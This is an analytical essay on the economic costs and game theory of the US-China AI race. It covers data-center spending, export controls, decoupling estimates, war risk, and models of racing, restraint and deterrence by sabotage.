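The claim is hard to trace to one author or one calculation. Graylin, the critic who doubts that the first company to reach AGI will make a fortune, has come closest to making it. In June 2026 he wrote that the United States "spends trillions winning this week's benchmark", meaning the latest test used to rank models. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview that summer, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he said that Americans were spending over $1 trillion a year on something that cost the Chinese $50 billion to $80 billion, and that Chinese models scored within 2 or 3 percent of American ones. He did not explain how he arrived at either spending figure.

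Other writers use "trillions" for different things. Graylin and Triolo (2025), in *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race*, asked what progress would be possible if the trillions in yearly defense budgets went elsewhere. Most of that money has nothing to do with AI. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28*, writes that Wall Street is betting tens of trillions of dollars on American AI, but he means what investors think the companies are worth. If share prices collapsed, shareholders would be poorer, but the buildings and chips would still be there. Cisco's fall in market value after the dot-com boom, which Graylin puts at about $431 billion, was a loss of this kind.

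Some critics of the race aren't concerned with money. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built and governed.

Graylin's comparison is the easiest version to test. If the whole difference between $1 trillion and $80 billion is waste, the United States would waste $920 billion a year, or more than $2 trillion in under three years. But the American figure may be too high. Graylin's own essay put American AI investment for 2026 at a little over $800 billion, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that its AI-generated transcript may contain errors.

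His Chinese figure looks more reasonable. According to a Hindi report by Zee News, Goldman Sachs expected the top Chinese internet companies to spend about $70 billion (converted from rupees) on AI infrastructure in 2026, or 15 to 20 percent of what the largest American cloud companies were then expected to spend. The $70 billion leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends. The same report cites a Stanford estimate that state-guided funds put roughly $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

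The subtraction also assumes that the United States could have gotten the same results at the Chinese price. Chinese developers learn from American research and train some models on the answers of American ones, so part of their saving depends on earlier American spending. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, expects the copying to go both ways (*Who'll win AI race?*, Harvard Gazette, 2026). Data centers also run models for customers, so a company with ten times as many chips as a competitor can serve far more customers even if their models get the same test score.

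### What it would take to waste a trillion

It is better to start with spending and calculate how much of it would have to be waste for the losses to reach trillions. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centers and other lasting assets in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Alphabet and Amazon raised their plans in July, so the final figure will probably be higher.

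If the four companies keep spending $725 billion a year through 2029, their five-year total, including the $410 billion from 2025, would be about $3.3 trillion. This is an illustration, not a forecast. It leaves out OpenAI, xAI and every Chinese company, and it includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

Rivalry would have to waste 30 percent of that sum for the loss to reach $1 trillion, and 60 percent for it to reach $2 trillion. The wasted share depends on how much of the spending would not have happened without China and how much of that extra spending earns nothing back. The table shows the loss for different values of each.

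| Share of the $3.3 trillion caused by the rivalry | If a quarter of that share is lost | If half is lost | If all of it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $80 billion | $170 billion | $330 billion |
| 30 percent | $250 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| 60 percent | $500 billion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |

Only three of the nine combinations produce a loss of at least $1 trillion. If the rivalry causes 30 percent of the spending, the loss reaches that level only if all of the extra data centers are worthless. If they earn back half their cost, the rivalry has to cause 60 percent of the spending to produce the same loss.

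The claim is easier to defend if total spending is larger. If these companies and their American competitors spent $6.6 trillion over the five years, $1 trillion would be only 15 percent of it. Even then, the rivalry would have to be the reason for a large part of private companies' spending.

### How much of the spending is due to China

If China had no AI industry, Google would still worry about losing its search business to OpenAI, and Microsoft and Amazon would still be competing for cloud customers. Furman thinks the companies' spending looks like an attempt to win markets where one firm takes most of the business, as Google did in search and Meta did in social networking. He doubts AI will work that way, because a person can switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing touch with anyone. If he is right, companies may be spending far too much because of a commercial mistake they could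 have made without competition from China.

Both governments also have domestic reasons to want AI. In *USA und China*, Harold James, a historian at Princeton, points to America's national debt, which recently passed $40 trillion and costs over $1 trillion a year in interest. Faster growth from AI would be a less painful way to deal with the debt than higher taxes or spending cuts. China wants machines to make up for its shrinking workforce. James thinks that Trump and Xi are also caught in a dangerous zero-sum logic, so he would not attribute all of the spending to these domestic problems, but the problems would remain if the rivalry ended.

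Much of the duplication in China has little to do with the United States, because the companies are mostly trying to beat one another. Graylin counts about 150 companies there making humanoid robots, in a market where he expects sales of only 50,000 to 100,000 this year. He also describes a food delivery company that trained a very large AI model, apparently as its founder's side project. Many of these companies will fail.

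The race may account for a larger share of the spending. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, describes hundreds of billions of dollars in AI investment as part of a "wartime footing" in Washington. The government did not order companies to spend that money, but fear of China may have made the spending easier. After Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. Samm Sacks told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to a proposal was a well-known way to get things done in Washington. If such appeals win contracts or stop rules that would have slowed construction, the rivalry causes some of the extra building, even when companies build for profit.

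Chinese competition can also push spending down. Baker says that Chinese companies typically charge less than a fifth of the American price for AI output, and often less than a tenth. An investor who expects prices like that has less reason to pay for another American data center. So it is uncertain whether China raises or lowers private investment, and the effect may differ from company to company.

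Any percentage here is highly uncertain, but 10 percent is much easier to defend than 60. The companies have strong commercial reasons for nearly everything they are building, and the evidence for a larger effect is mostly speeches and lobbying.

### How much of the extra building is lost

Graylin has a stronger case that companies are building too much. He says that data centers able to draw a gigawatt of power cost $10 billion to $12 billion to build two or three years ago and now cost $45 billion to $50 billion. Meanwhile, the price of AI output of a given quality has been falling more than tenfold each year. He thinks this combination of rising costs and falling prices is likely to end in disaster.

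These numbers are weaker evidence of waste than they seem. Newer chips produce much more output from the same power, so a gigawatt of capacity can bring in more revenue even as the price of each answer falls. Part of the higher construction cost may also be profit for companies that sell scarce chips. If a data center owner overpays a chipmaker by $1 billion, the chipmaker gains what the owner loses, so the United States is no poorer when both companies are American.

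The way companies finance the boom is more worrying. Large cloud companies invest in AI laboratories, which then sign contracts to rent computers from them. Graylin reports that stakes in private AI companies accounted for nearly 60 percent of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026. If the laboratories could not pay their bills, the cloud companies would lose money on both their stakes and the contracts. This is good evidence that a bubble is possible, though one could form without any rivalry between countries.

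Some of the investment would keep its value even after a crash. Chips go out of date within several years, but buildings and power connections last for decades, and another company can buy them cheaply. Which parts keep their value also depends on where the profits go. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* asks which layers of the industry will turn into commodities, products so alike that buyers choose on price. If models become commodities, the money spent training a slightly better one could be lost while the data centers stay busy running everyone's models.

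Duplication is easiest to see in training. Graylin says about a hundred laboratories around the world are building models that differ by a few percent, and that this makes demand for chips and power a hundred times what it needs to be. He proposes that they work together, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He thinks existing data centers could train a very capable shared model, which companies could then adapt for their own customers.

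The hundredfold figure can't be right for the industry. A hundred laboratories do not all use the same amount of computing power, and a single shared model would still need data centers to answer everyone's questions. An agreement between Washington and Beijing also wouldn't end most of the duplication, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be training similar models in the United States.

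Doing the same research twice can also be useful. When nobody knows which method will work, several teams are more likely to find it than one. Economists generally find that countries do too little research, because other people benefit from each discovery without paying for it. Charles Jones and John Williams estimated in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998) that the best level of US research spending was at least two to four times the actual level. Their estimate is old and covers the whole economy, but it is a good reason not to count every repeated experiment as waste.

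Rivalry can speed up invention too. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* points out that the space race produced landmark achievements as well as tension. In AI the clearest case is DeepSeek, which could not buy the best American chips and had to find ways to train good models on weaker ones. Anyone who now pays less for AI because of those methods has gained from the rivalry, and an estimate of its net cost should subtract that gain. *Economists call for closer Sino-US AI cooperation* (Wang, 2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Michael Spence as saying there is "almost no measurable difference" between the two countries' leading models. Even if this means the two countries are duplicating work, customers get lower prices because both can make nearly the same thing.

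On this evidence, the rivalry might waste a few hundred billion dollars of the four companies' spending by 2029. It could also waste much less, or even save them money they would otherwise have spent badly.

### Lost sales and a second chip industry

Export controls are easier to blame on the rivalry, because Washington adopted them to slow China down. In a mid-2025 article in The Cairo Review, Triolo put the cost of the disruption they caused at "hundreds of billions of dollars". He listed companies that the controls had hurt, including Nvidia and AMD in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Samsung in South Korea, and expected the effects to last a decade. But he didn't explain how he reached his figure or what period it covered.

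Other figures suggest that the race could waste trillions over several years. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, looked at how share prices reacted when Washington restricted sales to particular Chinese customers. American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, which reflects what investors expected the controls to cost them rather than a count of lost sales. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that new limits on its H20 chip would cost it about $8 billion of revenue in one quarter. At that rate, lost sales of that one product would exceed $30 billion a year.

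A lost sale costs the seller less than the sale price, however. If Nvidia could have sold China $8 billion of chips that cost $5 billion to make, losing the sale costs it $3 billion in profit, provided it can use the people and factories for something else. It may well be able to use the same factory space to make chips for American buyers. If Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, sells chips in Nvidia's place, Huawei gains part of what Nvidia loses. The two countries together lose the rest, mainly because China now uses worse chips and has to develop better ones from scratch.

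That second chip industry is the best example of duplication clearly caused by the rivalry. Graylin, who worked in China for most of the past 20 years, says his friends in the chip business began getting calls from the government as American sanctions arrived. Officials offered them money and help finding customers, and later made data centers buy some chips from Chinese suppliers. When Washington offered to sell China Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing turned it down to protect those suppliers. Graylin thinks the H200 is about twice as good as Huawei's chips. If so, a Chinese company needs about two Huawei chips, and more electricity, to do the work of one H200.

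These programs cost the public tens of billions of dollars. Congress set aside about $52.7 billion for the American chip industry in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. China's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, had 344 billion yuan, then worth about $47.5 billion. Tax breaks and local subsidies add a lot more in both countries. Not all of this spending is due to the rivalry over AI. American lawmakers were also responding to a recent shortage of ordinary chips for cars and worried about relying on Taiwan.

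Both countries get something for this money. A factory in Arizona would be very valuable if war cut off supplies from Taiwan, and Chinese companies no longer have to depend on the American government's permission. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, another essay by Graylin, says China eventually plans to sell complete AI systems, chips included, around the world. If that works, China's chip spending will have been a good investment, and the controls that led to it will have cost the United States a lot of money.

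Triolo also mentions that China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and some electric vehicle makers had to stop production. Western countries now want their own mines and refineries, which will cost more than buying from China. But these costs come from a trade conflict that covers far more than AI.

### The cost of separating the two economies

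The largest published estimates concern decoupling, in which countries break off trade and technical exchange. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cerdeiro and colleagues, models a world split into separate technology blocs. In its models, many countries would lose about 5 percent of their output. Countries would trade less high-technology equipment, and new ideas would spread more slowly.

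A later IMF paper, *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar and colleagues, 2023), gathered estimates from several models, which put the long-run cost of trade fragmentation at between 0.2 percent and about 7 percent of world output. Adding a technological split raised the loss to between 8 and 12 percent in some countries. In April 2025 Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization, warned that a world divided into two trading blocs could lose nearly 7 percent of its output.

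World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so these percentages amount to losses of roughly $200 billion to more than $7 trillion. The losses would recur every year, because the world would stay poorer than it could have been. Decoupling is the only kind of economic damage for which published calculations support a figure in the trillions.

But the AI race doesn't have to end in decoupling, and the two governments are currently easing tariffs. The high estimates describe a world in which whole blocs stop buying goods from each other, including food, clothes and cars. A ban on the best AI chips is a tiny part of that. The estimates vary so widely because the result depends on how many countries have to choose a side, how much trade they give up and how easily they can find other suppliers.

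Adding Triolo's figure to the IMF's would count some losses twice. Nvidia's lost chip sales in China are already part of the trade that a decoupling model removes. The cost of a second chip industry overlaps with both figures, because part of the loss from decoupling comes from countries making things they could have bought more cheaply.

### War and accidents

A war over Taiwan would cost more than all the wasted data centers. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that it would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of yearly global output. It modeled the loss of Taiwanese chips, the collapse of trade and the shock to financial markets. A blockade without an invasion would cost about half as much.

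The AI race is responsible only for the extra risk it creates. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises the chance of a war over Taiwan by one percentage point. If the war would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss from the race is $100 billion. An expected loss of $1 trillion would require an increase of ten percentage points. Triolo fears that the race could provoke Beijing into acting against Taiwan, but does not say how much likelier it makes a war. If the race leads China to rely on its own chips, the risk might fall because Beijing would worry less about who controls Taiwan's factories, or rise because China would have less to lose if those factories were destroyed.

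The cost of an AI accident is even harder to estimate. If companies skip tests because they fear China, and a model then shuts down hospitals or power grids, the damage could run into the trillions. Economists could estimate the cost of a blackout fairly well, but they have no comparable record to show how often AI would cause one, or how much of the danger comes from competition with China and how much from competition between American companies. A dollar figure would not be a useful measure of a disaster that killed most of humanity.

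These possibilities may be the best reason to worry about the race, but they do not show that it wastes money. A person who buys a faulty boiler wastes its price. If the boiler burns the house down, the loss is much larger and has little to do with that price. Limits on AI spending would save wasted money, while better testing or a working hotline could reduce the larger losses without any cut in spending.

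### An arms race that somebody counted

The nuclear arms race shows what a proper count would involve. In 1998 the Brookings Institution published *Atomic Audit*, edited by Stephen Schwartz, because the American government had never added up what its nuclear weapons cost. The book examined budgets from 1940 to 1996 and found that the country had spent nearly $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars. The total included the bombers, missiles and submarines that carried the weapons, defenses against a Soviet attack, and the cleanup of radioactive waste. Making the bombs themselves accounted for only about 7 percent.

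Prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so the nuclear program cost over $11 trillion in today's money, or about $200 billion a year. The four companies plan to spend more than three times that yearly amount in 2026. The difference reflects the size of the technology industry more than an arms race.

The nuclear audit was possible because one government paid for nearly everything and had one main reason for doing so. Without the Soviet Union, the United States would have built far fewer warheads, and the weapons earned no revenue to offset their cost. Data centers, by contrast, have paying customers, and their owners build them for several reasons. Even the nuclear audit measured spending, not waste, and no budget document can disprove the view that much of the money was well spent because the weapons prevented a third world war.

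AI spending is also different because private investors take most of the risk in the United States. Former Google head Eric Schmidt, historian Niall Ferguson and Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that a great power can afford only two of three things: a technological lead, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare (as translated in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文*, 2026). In 2024 the American government paid about $881 billion in interest, more than it spent on defense. But when Meta pays for a data center, the money does not come out of the defense budget. Meta's borrowing competes with the government's, which may push interest rates up a little, but taxpayers would face a large bill only if Washington rescued companies like Meta after a crash. In China, where state banks provide much of the money, losses from bad investments would fall more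 directly on the public.

CSIS reports that China is investing more narrowly than the United States, partly to avoid a bubble. If that continues, China, which has less to spend, may also waste less, and American investors would bear most of any losses from overbuilding.

An audit of the AI rivalry could start with public budgets, as the nuclear audit did. Chip subsidies, military AI contracts and spending on export control enforcement would not exist in their present form without a rival. The American chip law and China's third chip fund together come to about $100 billion, a tenth of $1 trillion.

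## Whether the contest is zero-sum

The AI contest between the United States and China is not zero-sum as a whole, because an AI disaster would hurt both countries and both could save money by racing less. But each side can have good reason to race even when both would be better off holding back. Whether a country has good reason to race depends on how much it would gain by racing alone, how much it would lose by holding back alone, and how likely the race is to end in disaster.

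### One table, two games

Suppose each government chooses either to race or to hold back on the most dangerous AI work. The scores in the table are invented, and a higher score means the government likes that result better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| US races | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

Washington does best by matching Beijing's choice, since holding back earns it 4 rather than 3 if Beijing holds back, and racing earns it 2 rather than 0 if Beijing races. Usually, though, it will not know what Beijing will do. Let p be the probability that Beijing holds back. Holding back then earns Washington 4p on average, while racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is greater than two-thirds. Beijing faces the same calculation.

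Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who doubts the others goes after the rabbit. Similarly, two governments that both want restraint could race because each is only 60 percent sure the other will hold back.

Raising the lone racer's score from 3 to 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If Beijing holds back, Washington gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If Beijing races, Washington gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both governments race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the dilemma as a thought experiment in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In it, two arrested partners in crime can each stay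 silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the familiar argument "if we don't build it, they will" has the same structure, but disputes that the game fits AI.

Neither game is zero-sum. In both, the two sides get a total of 8 points if both hold back and only 4 if both race. In a zero-sum contest, the total would be the same whatever the sides did, and no agreement could help both. People who call the AI race zero-sum often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agreement would help both sides but each would be tempted to break it. Such an agreement needs a way to catch or punish cheating. In a stag hunt, each side only needs enough confidence that the other will hold back.

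### What makes people disagree

Which game the two countries are in depends largely on how much either would gain by leading alone. If leading alone is worth 2, each side needs to be only 50 percent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. At 3.5, it needs to be 80 percent sure, and above 4 no amount of confidence is enough. Aschenbrenner's view that the leader could gain lasting dominance implies a very high value, while Graylin's view that rivals soon catch up and prices collapse implies a low one. The two could therefore agree about everything the Chinese government wants and still recommend opposite policies.

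The risk of disaster matters just as much. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone lead is worth 5, any race, by one side or both, brings a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each country loses 20 points. Each side's expected loss is then 2 points whenever anyone races. A lone racer now gets 3, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Two racers get 0 each, and a country that holds back while the other races gets −2. The risk has turned the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, in which holding back is again the better choice for a government that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will hold back too.

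Someone who expects great benefits from fast progress might prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, and so reject both games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment with payoffs like these. In each round, two players earned 2 each if both took risks, but only 1 each if both were careful. Over the whole game, a careful pair could expect 59 points each, while a risk-taking pair could expect 68 points each times their chance of avoiding disaster. Caution was therefore better for both players if the risk of disaster was above about 13 percent. Two people who agree about China could still disagree about racing because one puts that risk at 5 percent and the other at 20.

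A model can assume that the contest is zero-sum. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a number for how intense the rivalry is. If that number is 1, whatever one state gains in security the other loses. A state that pauses alone always loses ground under this formula, and the paper concludes that both states would cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for disaster, so a government that accepted it would not mind an AI accident that hurt both countries equally. It is hard to believe that any government thinks that way about every accident.

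Governments can also change the payoffs. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, suggests giving other countries access to frontier models that run on secure hardware, so that they have less reason to fear being left behind. Suppose this raises the score of a country that holds back alone in the first table from 0 to 1. Each side would then need to see only a one-half chance that the other will hold back, instead of two-thirds, for restraint to be worthwhile. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same offer would not stop either side from racing, because racing while the other holds back would still score higher than mutual restraint.

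The scores in these games are beliefs, so what people say can change them too. Werner argues that when companies tell Washington that AI is winner-take-all, Chinese leaders hear it as well, which gives them a reason to race. The anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy likewise warns that the idea of a zero-sum arms race could become self-fulfilling.

### The stag hunt argument

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong argue that AI competition is more like a stag hunt than a race. They define a race as a contest for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily stop the other from using. AI models differ on both counts, since Sam Altman could shut Chinese users out of OpenAI's services, and one person running a DeepSeek model does not stop anyone else from running it. They say some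 economists use the term "stag hunt" for goods like this, which people can share but owners can withhold. In their version, the stag is both the prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the other, and the gains from trade in AI.

Babic and Wong's conclusion doesn't follow from how people use the models. Two armies could run the same hacking software without interfering with each other, but an army that had it alone would lose its advantage once the other got a copy. The value of that advantage is what matters, and Babic and Wong do not estimate it. They argue that cooperation beats working alone, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. To show that the contest is a stag hunt, they would have to show that cooperation also beats being the only one ahead.

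Their example of a race is not zero-sum either. It is the scene in the film *Rebel Without a Cause* in which two teenagers drive toward a cliff and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. Game theorists call this chicken, and it differs from the other two games because a driver who is certain the other will keep going should swerve. If a mutual AI race were that deadly, a government would be better off holding back even if it knew its rival would not.

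Babic and Wong's argument works better for some parts of the contest than for others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave, treats races for new capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The incident channel could plausibly be a stag hunt. A government that received warnings without sending any would avoid some embarrassment, but the other side would eventually stop sending them. Military AI is a harder case, because secretly getting ahead could be worth much more than avoiding embarrassment. Babic and Wong also apply their argument to chip sales, which they think could bring Americans cheaper electronics and give Washington leverage. Those benefits are real but have to be weighed against any military advantage the chips give China.

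### Trading safety for speed

The table allows only two choices, but a laboratory can also cut safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first true AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. A team with skill of 0.6 and safety of 0.5 scores 0.1, so it beats a team with skill of 0.8 and safety of 1, which scores −0.2. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so the chance of disaster in this example is 50 percent.

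In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its "enmity". A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with full enmity considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then work out the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own level alone.

The table below shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when the largest possible difference in skill equals the head start a team would get by dropping every precaution.

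| | Teams know nobody's skill, even their own | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity makes the race more dangerous because it gives a team more reason to stop others from winning. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous too. A team's carelessness causes a disaster only if that team wins, and in a larger field it is less likely to win, so it bears less of the risk it creates. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

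Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that learns its own skill is low has reason to take risks. When everyone's skill is public, the danger comes from a close race, because the leader cuts its precautions until the second team no longer finds it worth competing. With full enmity and a skill lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. But once teams know their own skill, learning everyone else's can reduce the danger if enmity is low, as the two rows with half enmity show.

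These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause one. Teams in the model choose their safety level once, cannot bargain, watch one another or change course, and all dislike each other equally. That last assumption fits the AI industry badly, since the head of an American laboratory might fear a Chinese victory much more than a victory by an American rival.

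### Models in which rivals can respond

Later models relax some of these assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the chance of disaster rises as the more advanced company gets further ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing forever is not stable, and each company can hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so what each company expects of the other can decide the outcome, as in a stag hunt.

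Transparency encourages restraint in this model. If a company can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues reached a nearly opposite result because the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. When two countries have a deal and can react to cheating, each has good reason to want the other's progress to be visible, but without a deal, learning that a rival is close behind may make a government more reckless.

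American officials would be hard to persuade to adopt Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint. In their model, the leading company pauses at some distance ahead of safety research, while the company behind keeps racing and may draw level. The two can then advance together at the pace of safety research. An American government that followed this plan might have to let China catch up, whereas Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead during a slowdown. The plan also has to start early, because companies that are already too far ahead of safety research may decide that waiting would take too long and keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, although they modeled companies that care only about profit.

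Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modeled two states that choose either to race toward superintelligence or to pause to make it safer. They assume that if the winner has raced, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. They score a safe victory as 1. If the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, their formulas produce three results:

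- Both states race if losing control would cost less than about 1.6, or 1.6 times what a safe victory is worth.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

These limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the states are less certain that a given lead in capability will bring victory.

When the states are unequal, one may pause while the other races. Suppose one state would have a 90 percent chance of winning if both paused, and losing control carries a penalty of 2. In the model, that state pauses and the weaker one races, because cutting corners is its best hope of winning. This fits Chan's account, in which Chinese developers want to speed up to close the gap. It counts against the argument that American restraint would make China more careful.

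Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes as signs that people now see losing control of AI as a greater harm than before, so a moratorium may be closer than many assume. This evidence is weak, since signing a letter is much easier than giving up a military advantage. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The paper's model also treats each country as a single decision-maker and leaves out the option of continuing development more carefully.

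RAND researchers have reached different conclusions depending on what their models include. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, compares state strategies under different beliefs about costs, the arrival date of AGI and the returns along the way. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. These models can only show which choices would make sense for a government that already had a view on the risks, not how large the risks are.

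### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a country would have to get past three dangers to win.

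The first is war. If an American project would soon leave China defenseless, Beijing would have reason to attack it or steal from it. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or thought it could win the race itself. If China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have little reason to race against it. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. And if China expected to win, it would have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

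The second danger is losing control of the technology, which would be catastrophic if it could defeat every army in the world. It could give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to keep up. Such fast progress would leave little time to test ways of controlling it. The third danger is that whoever controlled such a system could also overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

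Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists the unequal scores in the reverse of the usual order.) With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one-ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why they think even imperfect checks on compliance could be enough.

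In another example from the same paper, the United States would need to be much surer of China's restraint before holding back. Suppose it thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance of disaster or Chinese domination if it does not. A government that only wants to avoid the worst outcome would build it, unless it were more than 90 percent sure that China would hold back. The two thresholds, 11 and 90 percent, differ because they reflect different views of how much harm racing would do. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is, so we cannot tell from their argument which threshold is closer to the right one.

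The main reply is that neither government could trust the other to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object to moratoriums in general because armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid. Each side would suspect the other of working in secret, and a treaty without reliable verification would be "toothless". Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites could see. Satellites would help detect a new complex in the desert, but they would help less if a company used data centers it already ran for ordinary customers.

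People who want to win a long contest for markets can also accept most of *The Manhattan Trap* and keep competing. In it, Katzke and Futerman criticize a race to superintelligence but say a country can pursue a general lead in technology without such a race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also think a bid for dominance would be dangerous, but they rely on threats to prevent it. One of the colleagues, Alexandr Wang, told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI war". The group expects that if any state came close to gaining an overwhelming advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

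A state could start by spying on an AI project, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage its training. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or their power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think projects are too exposed to prevent such attacks. Missiles can hit any data center above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

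The threat of sabotage lowers the value of a lone lead in the table. Suppose a lone lead is worth 5 and a sabotaged bid is worth nothing. A 20 percent chance of sabotage then lowers the average value of racing alone to 4, the same as mutual restraint. At 40 percent it falls to 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes the stag hunt in the first table. Each government has to believe the other would carry out its threat, but neither has to trust the other's good intentions.

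Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out how they would respond to a dangerous project, build data centers far from cities, and improve their cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles. They also want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They see the standoff as temporary, because states that wanted the benefits of better AI would have reason to accept more openness to avoid attack.

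The main objection is that sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that better security could make hacking and covert sabotage impossible, leaving missiles as the only threat. A government would then have to choose between accepting a rival's lead and bombing a nuclear power. If it thought bombing would probably lead to nuclear war, it might accept the lead, and a rival that expected this would not be deterred.

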